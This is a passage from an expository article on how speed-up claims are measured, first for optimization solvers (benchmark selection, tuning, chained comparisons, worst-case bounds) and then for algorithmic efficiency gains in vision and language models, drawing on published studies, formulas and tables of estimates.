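Collections of test problems are also biased. People tend to submit problems because they were hard to solve, which favors new software. But people also tend to write models that current solvers can handle, so the collections rarely include formulations that were impractical to solve at the time.

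Choosing instances after seeing the results is much worse, because two good solvers can differ greatly on a single problem. In a 2010 test by Mittelmann, Gurobi solved one instance in 232 seconds, while CPLEX was still running after 50,000 seconds. On another, CPLEX needed 147 seconds and Gurobi had not finished after 60,000 seconds. A vendor could make either solver look hundreds of times faster than the other by reporting only the instance that favors it.

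In 2018, Gurobi advertised that it was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress, based on 99 instances it had picked from MIPLIB 2017. On all 240 instances of the official benchmark, Mittelmann's runs with 12 threads found it 1.48 and 2.01 times faster. Gurobi retracted the claim and apologized, but IBM and FICO still asked Mittelmann to remove CPLEX and Xpress from his benchmarks. He then removed Gurobi too, which ended the main public comparison of the three leading solvers.

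### Tuning, settings and luck

Vendors can also tune a solver to a public benchmark without changing the list of instances. Koch and colleagues report considerable tuning on the 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, which may have made their estimate of progress too high. The old solvers came out long before either edition, so they could not have been tuned to them. A tuned solver should gain more on public problems than on ones its developers have never seen, so a new set of customer models would be a good test.

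Default settings raise a similar problem, because Koch and colleagues ran every solver as shipped. If the newer defaults are better chosen, as they may be, an expert adjusting the settings by hand could have sped up the old solvers more than the new ones. But the new solvers have more settings to adjust, so they might instead have gained more. Rerunning the old software with a few alternative settings would show how much this matters. Most people who never change the settings would still count better defaults as progress.

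Chance can also change how long a solver searches, through the order of a model's requirements and the random seed that breaks ties between equally good options. In Koch and colleagues' reordering test, the variability score (zero means no variation) averaged 0.138 for the old solvers and 0.070 for the new ones on one thread, but 0.114 for the new ones on eight threads, so most of the improvement in stability disappears when the solver works in parallel.

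Mittelmann's results from 2013 show how much luck can affect a comparison between solvers. On 25 erratic instances, CPLEX was 1.65 times faster than Gurobi. When he ran each solver with five random seeds and kept the best run, CPLEX's average time fell by 31% and Gurobi's by 55%, which left CPLEX only about 1.09 times faster.

For each MILP instance, the new virtual best solver keeps the fastest of six runs (three products, each on one thread and on up to eight threads), while the old one keeps the faster of two. The extra runs give the new one more chances of a lucky result, which probably accounts for a small part of the factor of 50.

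### Why harder problems gain more

Speed-ups tend to be greater on larger or more difficult problems. In the 2004 CPLEX study, the average speed-up was 12, but it was 528 on the hardest instances. Between 1997 and 2001, LP software became 2.3 times faster on average over 677 instances, but more than 20 times faster on models with more than 500,000 rows. An earlier study of MILP from 1996 to 2011 found that problems that were already quick to solve did not get faster, and that difficult ones contributed most of the gain.

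Koch and colleagues describe a typical history for a MILP instance. At first no solver can solve it. Then a new method makes it solvable, and for some years both software and hardware reduce the running time. Once it is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware. The measured speed-up therefore depends on which part of this history the test covers.

When a very large linear program called zib03 became public in 2008, no software could solve it. CPLEX solved it in 139 days in 2009, and about a decade later modern software on a machine with 88 cores took 16.5 hours. Hardware and software together therefore gave a speed-up of about 200 from 2009. No finite speed-up can be calculated from 2008, because there is no solution time for that year.

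A single average is a poor guide for any particular user. Someone whose model took two seconds to solve in 2001 may have gained nothing from twenty years of better software, while someone with a hard model may now solve it thousands of times faster. Some AI training methods also bring larger gains at larger scale.

The figure of 528 may be somewhat too high because the researchers chose the instances by how long the old solver took. Some of those runs were slow partly through bad luck, so the new solver would have looked faster on them even if it were no better. A fairer rule counts an instance as hard if either solver takes a long time on it.

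### The trillionfold claim

The largest speed-up cited for MILP is a factor of one trillion (10^12), which Mittelmann gives on a slide without a derivation. *NP-overrated* (Gruhn, 2026) cites a similar figure from a statistics paper, a 450 billion-fold speed-up from hardware and algorithms combined between 1991 and 2015.

The trillion-fold speed-up must include hardware gains, because even the version-to-version gains that Bixby calculated for software alone multiply to only about 1.3 million (29,530 for CPLEX times 43.2 for Gurobi).

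Hardware would then have to contribute a factor of about 780,000 for the total speed-up to reach a trillion. Tests with real solvers suggest a much smaller hardware factor. Bixby's estimate of 1,600 for 1988 to 2004 and Koch and colleagues' estimate of 20 for about 2001 to 2020 multiply to 32,000, and they cover a longer period. Multiplying that by Bixby's software estimate gives a total of about 41 billion. A factor of 780,000 looks more like the growth in the peak speed of the largest supercomputers, and a MILP solver cannot use most of that speed.

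The software part also has a problem, because the set of models in Bixby's chain changed from step to step. To see how this can affect the measured speed-up, suppose we run four releases of a solver on three models, with a time limit of 30,000 seconds.

| Model | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Timeout | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Q | Timeout | Timeout | 30 s | 30 s |
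| R | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | 30 s |

Each timeout counts as 30,000 seconds. The first comparison uses only P and gives a speed-up of 1,000. The second uses P and Q, with speed-ups of 1 and 1,000, so the geometric mean is 31.6. The third uses all three models and gives 10. Multiplying the three speed-ups gives about 316,000, but comparing release 1 directly with release 4 gives exactly 1,000 for every model.

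If all three models had entered every comparison, each step would have given 10, and the product would have matched the direct result. Multiplying successive gains is safe only when the models stay the same. In Bixby's defense, release 1 might have needed far longer than 30,000 seconds to solve R, so 1,000 could be much too low, but the chain doesn't measure how much longer. It also assumes that Gurobi 1.0 and CPLEX 11.0 are equally fast, so any error in that assumption carries into the final speed-up.

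Bixby's chain implies that MILP software became about 1.8 times faster each year, which would compound to more than a 127,000-fold speed-up over twenty years. Koch and colleagues' factor of 50 amounts to about 1.22 times faster each year. The two estimates cover different years, but the changing set of models and the treatment of unsolved ones probably account for much of the gap.

### Better bounds and faster programs

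Theorists measure progress by proving worst-case bounds rather than by timing programs. A worst-case bound is a limit on the number of steps an algorithm can need on any instance of a given size. An algorithm is polynomial if this limit grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released papers that settled several old questions of this kind. One of the results was a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Kalai (2026) discusses the results in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*. A month earlier, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) had listed the existence of such an algorithm as an outstanding open question.

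As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, researchers already had polynomial algorithms for LP, but the bounds on the number of steps also grew with the number of digits in the data. In the help-desk problem, changing the cost of a shift from $200 to $200.01 would raise the bound. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, the bound depends only on the number of variables and requirements, and the help-desk problem has three of each.

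No timings of the new algorithm against existing solvers appear to have been published by early December 2026, so its practical speed is unknown. The new bound alone is unlikely to mean a speed-up in practice. It no longer depends on the number of digits, but commercial solvers store numbers in a fixed-length format, so the number of digits hardly varies between instances and users barely notice its effect on running time.

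A bound also has to cover the worst possible instance, which may look nothing like a real one. The simplex method moves along the edges of the region of valid plans, from corner to corner. Another of OpenAI's November papers proved that for some regions even the shortest such path is too long for any polynomial bound. But Huiberts reports that the smallest region in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and that real simplex programs do not follow the theoretical model. For example, they alter the requirements slightly, and she and her colleagues had already shown that simplex methods with such changes run in polynomial time.

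The ellipsoid method is the opposite case. It has a polynomial bound for LP, but Princeton University's lecture slides *Linear Programming III* include the warning "This is a theoretical result. Do not implement." For a problem with 1,000 variables, 1,000 requirements and a million bits of data, the slides' formula gives about 10^18 operations, on numbers that may be about a million bits long.

Bounds can also hide enormous constants. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for SAT, the logic problem from the Time Leap Challenge, with a better worst-case bound than theorists had thought possible. Recht (2026) says in *Galactus the Devourer* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 10^(10^25) variables. Fortnow (2026) predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that no version of it will beat the method that practical SAT solvers use.

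Sometimes the improvement itself is tiny. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such results, lists a new bound for multiplying large whole numbers. The old bound was *n* log *n* for *n*-digit numbers, and the first improvement lowered the logarithm's exponent from 1 by about 1.6 × 10^-55. Within weeks, others had increased the reduction to about 0.0015. Even that would save only about 0.6% of the computation for numbers with a trillion binary digits, assuming the new method added no overhead.

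Programs can also get faster without better bounds. LP solvers became about nine times faster over two decades when, according to Koch and colleagues, LP theory made little progress. Theoretical work can still speed up solvers later. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 paper on interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the region of feasible solutions instead of along its edges, led to the barrier methods that greatly sped up LP in the 1990s. OpenAI's LP algorithm could eventually lead to a similar speed-up, but only timed runs would show it.

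### A checklist for speed-up claims

1. Check that both programs ran on the same computer with the same number of threads. If they did not, the figure includes hardware.
2. Find out how many instances the old program failed on and what time the researchers assigned to each failure. Ask for the speed-up on instances that both programs solved, with the share of newly solved instances next to it.
3. Find out which mean they used. Recalculate an arithmetic mean as a geometric one if the individual times are available.
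4. Ask who chose the instances, and whether they had seen the results first. Look for a minimum running time that removed easy instances, and for instances that the new program could not solve.
5. Check whether the developers could have tuned the new program to the test problems.
6. Compare the effort that went into each program's settings and the number of runs each one got.
7. Look for separate results by difficulty, with the groups defined by both programs' times.
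8. If the figure is a product of several comparisons, check that they all used the same instances. Ask for a direct test of the first version against the last.
9. Make sure that somebody timed a program. A better worst-case bound is not a speed-up.

In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) tested OpenAI's model as an agent on ten open MIPLIB problems for which solvers had failed to find or prove the best answer in nine years. The agent wrote methods tailored to each problem and outperformed existing software. Its runs averaged about 30 minutes across all the problem types Rybin tried. Koch and colleagues consider such progress on unsolved problems more important than speed.

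But the test cannot measure a speed-up. Rybin chose the problems because solvers had failed on them, so any ratio would depend on the time assigned to those failures. The agent could also search the internet, and the literature already contained the best answers to a few problems in the wider test. The agent's 30 minutes included the work of a large language model running on data-center hardware, so that time is not comparable with 30 minutes of CPLEX on a desktop. A fair comparison of speed would use problems that both the agent and ordinary solvers can finish, and would count the computation each used.

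## Estimating efficiency gains in vision and language models from published results

Researchers measuring software progress in AI can rarely rerun old methods at full size, because training a large model costs far more than running a solver for a day, so most work from published results. They compare the performance and training compute of models from different years to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. For language models, most estimates put the decline at several-fold a year, with very wide margins of error.

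### Matching AlexNet with less computation

One early estimate comes close to a solver test, because the researchers retrained the old model, AlexNet. This program for classifying photographs set off the current interest in neural networks in 2012. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation later designs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

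The target was 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet and a series of later designs from scratch, mostly with public code and its suggested settings. They counted the operations each one used before it matched AlexNet:

training compute = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

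An epoch is one pass through the training images. A design can save computation by learning in fewer epochs or by using fewer operations in each.

| Design | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per epoch | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

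GoogLeNet used about 2.6 times as many operations per epoch as AlexNet, but it needed so few epochs that the total still fell.

The cost of training can fall much faster than the number of operations. In a public competition to reach 92.9% accuracy on ImageNet, the cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold reduction in operations for the same accuracy. The fall in cost also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip.

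The measured gain depends on details of the training. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The gain also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of images changes the model. The public code cut the rate tenfold at set points, and many designs matched AlexNet at epoch 31, right after the first cut. When Hernandez and Brown instead lowered the rate smoothly for the later designs, keeping AlexNet's original schedule, the later designs' measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, although their final accuracy hardly changed.

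The choice of target can matter even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated halving times for several targets, using a stricter measure that counts only the model's single best guess. AlexNet scores about 63% on this measure.

| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

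A halving time of 0.67 months would mean that efficiency improves about 250,000-fold a year. Early designs might not reach 88% with any realistic amount of compute, so almost all of the improvement counts as better methods. Solver researchers have the same difficulty with problems that old software never finishes.

### Fitting a formula to many vision models

To avoid depending on one target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to the published results of 124 ImageNet models. They took at most three models from each paper and left out later reimplementations, whose reported accuracy they found unreliable. Few papers reported training compute, so they estimated it from each model's design or training time, often assuming the chips ran at 30% of their rated peak.

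The formula gives each model a score for effective compute, *C*, and another for effective data, *D*. A logistic function, σ, turns each score into a fraction between 0 and 1, and the predicted accuracy is the product of the two fractions:

accuracy ≈ σ(*C*) × σ(*D*)

A model with too little data therefore stays inaccurate however much computation it gets. The effective-compute score grows with the logarithm of actual compute and also with the calendar year:

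*C* = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

The halving time follows from the last two terms. Halving a model's compute lowers *C* by 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107, and each year of progress adds 0.159. Better methods therefore make up for the lost compute in 0.107 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years, or about eight months. Refitting the formula to resampled versions of the data gave a mean of 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. That is a gain of about 2.5-fold per year, with an interval from 1.4-fold to 10-fold.

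The central estimate implies progress nearly twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown's does. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference partly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target. But in their table even a 60% target gives a halving time of 7.7 months, so the target cannot explain much of the gap. They also point to faster software libraries for GPUs, but these should have little effect on an operation count, except where the researchers inferred the count from training time. The gap may simply reflect how much such estimates vary with the models and training details used.

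Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much methods, compute and data each contributed to improved accuracy. The estimates depend on which factor is changed first, so they averaged over every possible order to get what are known as Shapley values. Better methods accounted for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but 25% of the improvement between two later models, ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L.

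### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They started from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain if the model and its dataset were infinitely large. The other letters are constants, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as the model and its dataset grow.

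To represent progress, Ho and colleagues replaced *N* and *D* with effective amounts that grow with time:

*N*_eff = *N* × e^(*g*_N × *t*)

*D*_eff = *D* × e^(*g*_D × *t*)

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date. If *g*_D is 0.7, for example, a dataset of a given size is worth about twice as much after one year, because e^0.7 ≈ 2. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and the halving time is:

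halving time = ln 2 / (*g*_N + *g*_D)

Ho and colleagues collected data on more than 400 language models that they or others had tested on two long-established sources of text, Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the necessary information. The team tried around 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or a gain of about 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

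Extrapolating this trend, Ho and colleagues concluded that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute. Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023, which is the span of the dataset. The dates matter because a halving time of 8.4 months implies a gain of about 7,400-fold over nine years and 20,000-fold over ten. The uncertainty in the rate matters far more, since the 95% interval for the gain over ten years runs from about 340-fold to more than 100 million-fold.

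Ho and colleagues found no two models in this dataset that differed in efficiency by even 10,000-fold, let alone 22,000-fold, although few people in 2014 trained language models large enough to show such a difference. They also warn that some innovations may help only large models. Over the same period, the compute used in training grew about a million-fold, and they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to that growth.

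Ho and colleagues used the same data to assess the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use. They estimated that it cuts the compute needed to match earlier designs by a factor of 7.2 (its "compute-equivalent gain"), with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A gain of 7.2 equals almost two years of progress at the average rate.

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) reports that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the 2024 study's code that had little effect on the numbers. With updated data, the estimate is still about threefold a year, but the 95% interval is wider, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

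### Whitfill's objection

Later models generally had both more compute and better methods, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate with a regression. Ho and colleagues name this as one source of their uncertainty. Whitfill's main criticism concerns a different problem, which a larger dataset would not solve.

The 2024 formula treats all developers as having equally good methods on any given date. In practice, some have better methods than others, and a developer's methods may affect how much data and compute it chooses to use. Whitfill showed that this can bias the estimate in either direction in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025).

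Developers with the best methods may use less data than their rivals because they can release a leading model without the largest datasets. Small datasets would then be associated with good results, so the regression would underestimate the benefit of extra data. It would attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time and overestimate the rate of progress. But the developers with the best methods may instead have the largest datasets, in which case the regression would overestimate the benefit of extra data and underestimate the rate of progress.

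Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 93% a year when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. These estimates depend on how much the simulated developers differ, and Whitfill advises against taking the exact numbers seriously.

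Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. Their regression gives a data exponent β of around 0.04, whereas experiments that keep the training method fixed give around 0.37. The estimated rate of progress in using data is the yearly coefficient divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high.

This factor of nine applies to the annual rate, not to the total. If the whole rate were nine times lower, methods would improve by only about 12% a year, the halving time would be more than six years, and the total gain over the decade would be about threefold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the correction as about an order of magnitude, which a reader could easily take to mean that the total falls from 22,000-fold to 2,200-fold.

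Such a large correction is hard to justify from the two exponents, because they come from different formulas. The formula for the fixed-method experiments includes *E*, the error that no model can remove, while Ho and colleagues' preferred formula leaves it out. Suppose the true loss is 2 plus a reducible part that starts at 1 and falls with an exponent of 0.37 as data increases. A hundredfold increase in data cuts the reducible part to 0.18 and the total from 3 to 2.18. A formula without *E* would need an exponent of only about 0.07 to fit the same fall. The yearly coefficient would shrink in the same proportion, so dividing it by the exponent could still give the right rate of progress. Ho and colleagues report that including *E* made no practical difference to their halving times.

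Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The underlying objection is much better supported than this number. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Controlled experiments avoid the bias because the researcher decides which method each model uses and how much compute it gets.

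### Joining 38 benchmarks into one scale

Prediction error on old Wikipedia passages is also a narrow measure of what current models can do. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, cover more abilities, but most stay useful for only a year or two. A benchmark is little use for comparing models that all score close to zero because it is too hard for them, or close to 100% because it is too easy.

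Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose models A and B take an easy test, and models B and C take a hard one. B's two scores show how the tests compare, so one can also compare A with C, even though they have no test in common. The team did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with results on three or fewer. Their formula is:

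score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope controls how quickly the score rises as capability increases. On the fitted scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of about 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

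A single number cannot represent every skill. Some Claude models, for instance, did better on a software benchmark than the formula predicted and worse on one that involved images. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained about 71% of the variation on average.

To turn capability into an efficiency gain, the team then assumed:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

*k* measures the benefit of more compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimating *k* requires models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. Only three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series and with four models each, had enough public data. Their average *k* was 0.168. With that value, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

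Each family on its own gives a different answer.

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

The results vary so much because *k* enters the calculation twice. A smaller *k* means that compute helps less, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress, and the yearly rise in *b* is larger. Dividing this larger rise by the smaller *k* gives the exponent in the annual gain, so a modest error in *k* becomes a large error in the gain. Such an error is likely with only four models in a family. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

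They also tracked the models with the highest *b* at each date, rather than the most capable ones, which raised the central estimate to ninefold a year. The estimate therefore also depends on how the frontier is defined. Like the 2024 formula, this one assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every training scale, but the team did not have enough data to check that.

### Data quality, post-training and running costs

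Better training data may account for much of what most of these studies call "algorithmic progress". A regression cannot show whether a model needed less text because of a better method or better text. In the February 2026 article, Ho applies the estimate of tenfold a year to GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared nearly six years apart. The estimate implies that methods became about a million times more efficient, but the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that. Ho suspects that most of the gain comes from data, including text generated by other models. Hernandez and Brown's experiment mostly avoids this problem because all their models learned from ImageNet, so it also misses any gain from choosing better data.

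Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, can make training look as if it took less compute than it did. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, but developers do not always disclose how they made a model.

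Public data on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the initial training on text, is even harder to find. The 2024 study left this stage out. Later studies use the scores of finished models, so they include some of the benefits of post-training, but they often leave out its compute. Post-training has become more important since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about ten times more training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on its capability index, which builds on the Rosetta Stone method, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

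Reasoning models also use more computation each time they answer a question, and none of the training estimates count it. If a developer raises a model's score by letting it reason for longer, the model looks more efficient to train even though the computation has partly moved from training to use. A developer may instead train a small model for unusually long so that it needs less compute to run, which makes its training look inefficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports one estimate that each 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute from such trades cuts running compute about tenfold.

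Studies of running costs therefore measure something else. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, which includes the effects of cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both effects by using only open models and dividing by the fall in hardware prices, and estimated about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that result with the eight-month halving time and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three figures are close but only weakly confirm one another, because one concerns the cost of running models and another is a guess.

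### The range of estimates in 2026

The lowest recent estimate comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100s. Like the AlexNet test, it holds the target fixed, and each record includes its full code and training history. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) compared the records with a reconstruction of GPT-2's 2019 training and found that the operations needed had fallen about 30-fold by 2026, or 1.6-fold a year. Within the competition, almost all of the time saved came from using fewer operations.

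Including better use of training data raises the total to about 300-fold, or roughly 2.2-fold a year, but this estimate depends on uncertain accounts of how OpenAI trained GPT-2. Contestants may also have found tricks that work only on this small model, which would make the measured gain too high. On the other hand, the rules exclude innovations that help only in larger models.

Much higher estimates come from drawing a line through the models that reached a given capability with the least compute at each date. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this for models from 2023 to 2025 and found gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training. "Catch-up" means matching a capability that another model has already reached, which is easier when developers can learn from that model.

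Such lines are often based on only a few models, and two releases close together can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, efficiency would increase 244 million-fold in a year.

The table converts the main estimates to gains per year. Intervals are 95% unless marked otherwise.

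| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Vision models, from 2012 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (1.5 to 64 with updated data) |
| Gundlach | Small language model, fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6 | None given |
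| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 across families |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 20 (overall guess) | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 (best guess) | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The last row comes from Ho's review of the published estimates, the most recent attempt to weigh all the evidence. The intervals of those estimates together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and Ho settled on about tenfold. This is higher than the 2024 study's figure partly because it includes post-training, which that study excluded. One comparison in the article implies a gain of only two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scored far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho describes the tenfold figure as a best guess that might change from one day to the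 next.

The seven estimates are also not fully independent. Ho is the first author of the 2024 and 2025 studies and the sole author of the 2026 article, and Erdil and Besiroglu also worked on the 2024 study. Much of the underlying data comes from Epoch AI, which collects the benchmark scores and estimates the training compute of models whose developers do not disclose it. An error in those compute estimates could affect several rows of the table.

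Other recent publications still use various figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can keep control of advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still took its baseline partly from the older halving times of 8.4 months for language and nine months for vision.

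Which of these figures to use depends on the question. For the initial training of language models up to 2023, the central estimate is about threefold a year. For all training today, the best available guess is tenfold a year, and a careful calculation would also try twofold and 50-fold. The level of capability matters too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over its sample period. But the least compute anyone needed to reach some modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. That figure is larger because it also includes individual developers' own techniques and unusually efficient single models.

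## Testing innovations one at a time, and why the gain depends on training scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments on several major changes that developers made to language models between 2012 and 2023. This avoided the bias that Whitfill found in regressions. Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain on their own. The two largest gains came from the Transformer design and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and both gains grow with the size of the training run.

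### The gain as a function of compute

Studies usually report a compute-equivalent gain as one number. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function, *f*(*C*), because the gain may depend on the size of the training run. A model trained with the new method using *C* / *f*(*C*) FLOP performs as well as a model trained with the old method using *C* FLOP. For example, if *f*(10^20) is 4, the new method needs 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP to match the old method at 10^20 FLOP.

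Suppose that the loss under each method follows a power law:

loss = *E* + *a* / *C*^α

As in the earlier scaling law, *E* is the error that no model can remove, and α sets how quickly the rest falls. *E* is the same for both methods because it comes from the text itself. Setting the old method's loss at *C* equal to the new method's loss at *C* / *f*(*C*) gives:

*f*(*C*) = (*a*_old / *a*_new)^(1/α_new) × *C*^(1 − α_old/α_new)

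If the two exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute.

If two methods both have an exponent of 0.1 and *a*_old is 7.2% larger than *a*_new, the gain is 1.072^10, or about 2, however large the run. If the new method instead has an exponent of 0.125, and *a*_new is chosen so that the gain is still 2 at 10^16 FLOP, the gain grows as *C*^0.2, or tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in compute.

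| Compute with old method | Gain, equal exponents | Gain, larger new exponent | Compute with new method, larger exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2 | 2 | 5 × 10^15 |
| 10^21 | 2 | 20 | 5 × 10^19 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 200 | 5 × 10^23 |

In the same example, the gain falls below 1 for runs smaller than about 3 × 10^14 FLOP. A researcher limited to runs that small would conclude that the new method was worse and might abandon it.

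### Removing one improvement at a time

For their ablations, Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, retrained the model on 20 tokens per parameter, and tried at least three learning rates for each version. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version achieved.

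| Change | Purpose of the component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network at a stable size | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Adjusts the parameters after each batch of text | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms values inside each layer | 1.17 |
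| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | Normalizes with a simpler calculation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of the adjustments during training | Under 1.05 |

The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The team built a "retro" Transformer with four of the components changed back to roughly their 2017 versions. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the whole path from an older LSTM model to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

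Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the engine does not suit the other parts. Similarly, an old component can reduce a modern model's efficiency more than it reduced the efficiency of models in its own time. In solvers, by contrast, the remaining methods often compensate for a missing one. In both fields, the reliable way to measure the total gain is to compare the complete old method with the complete new one.

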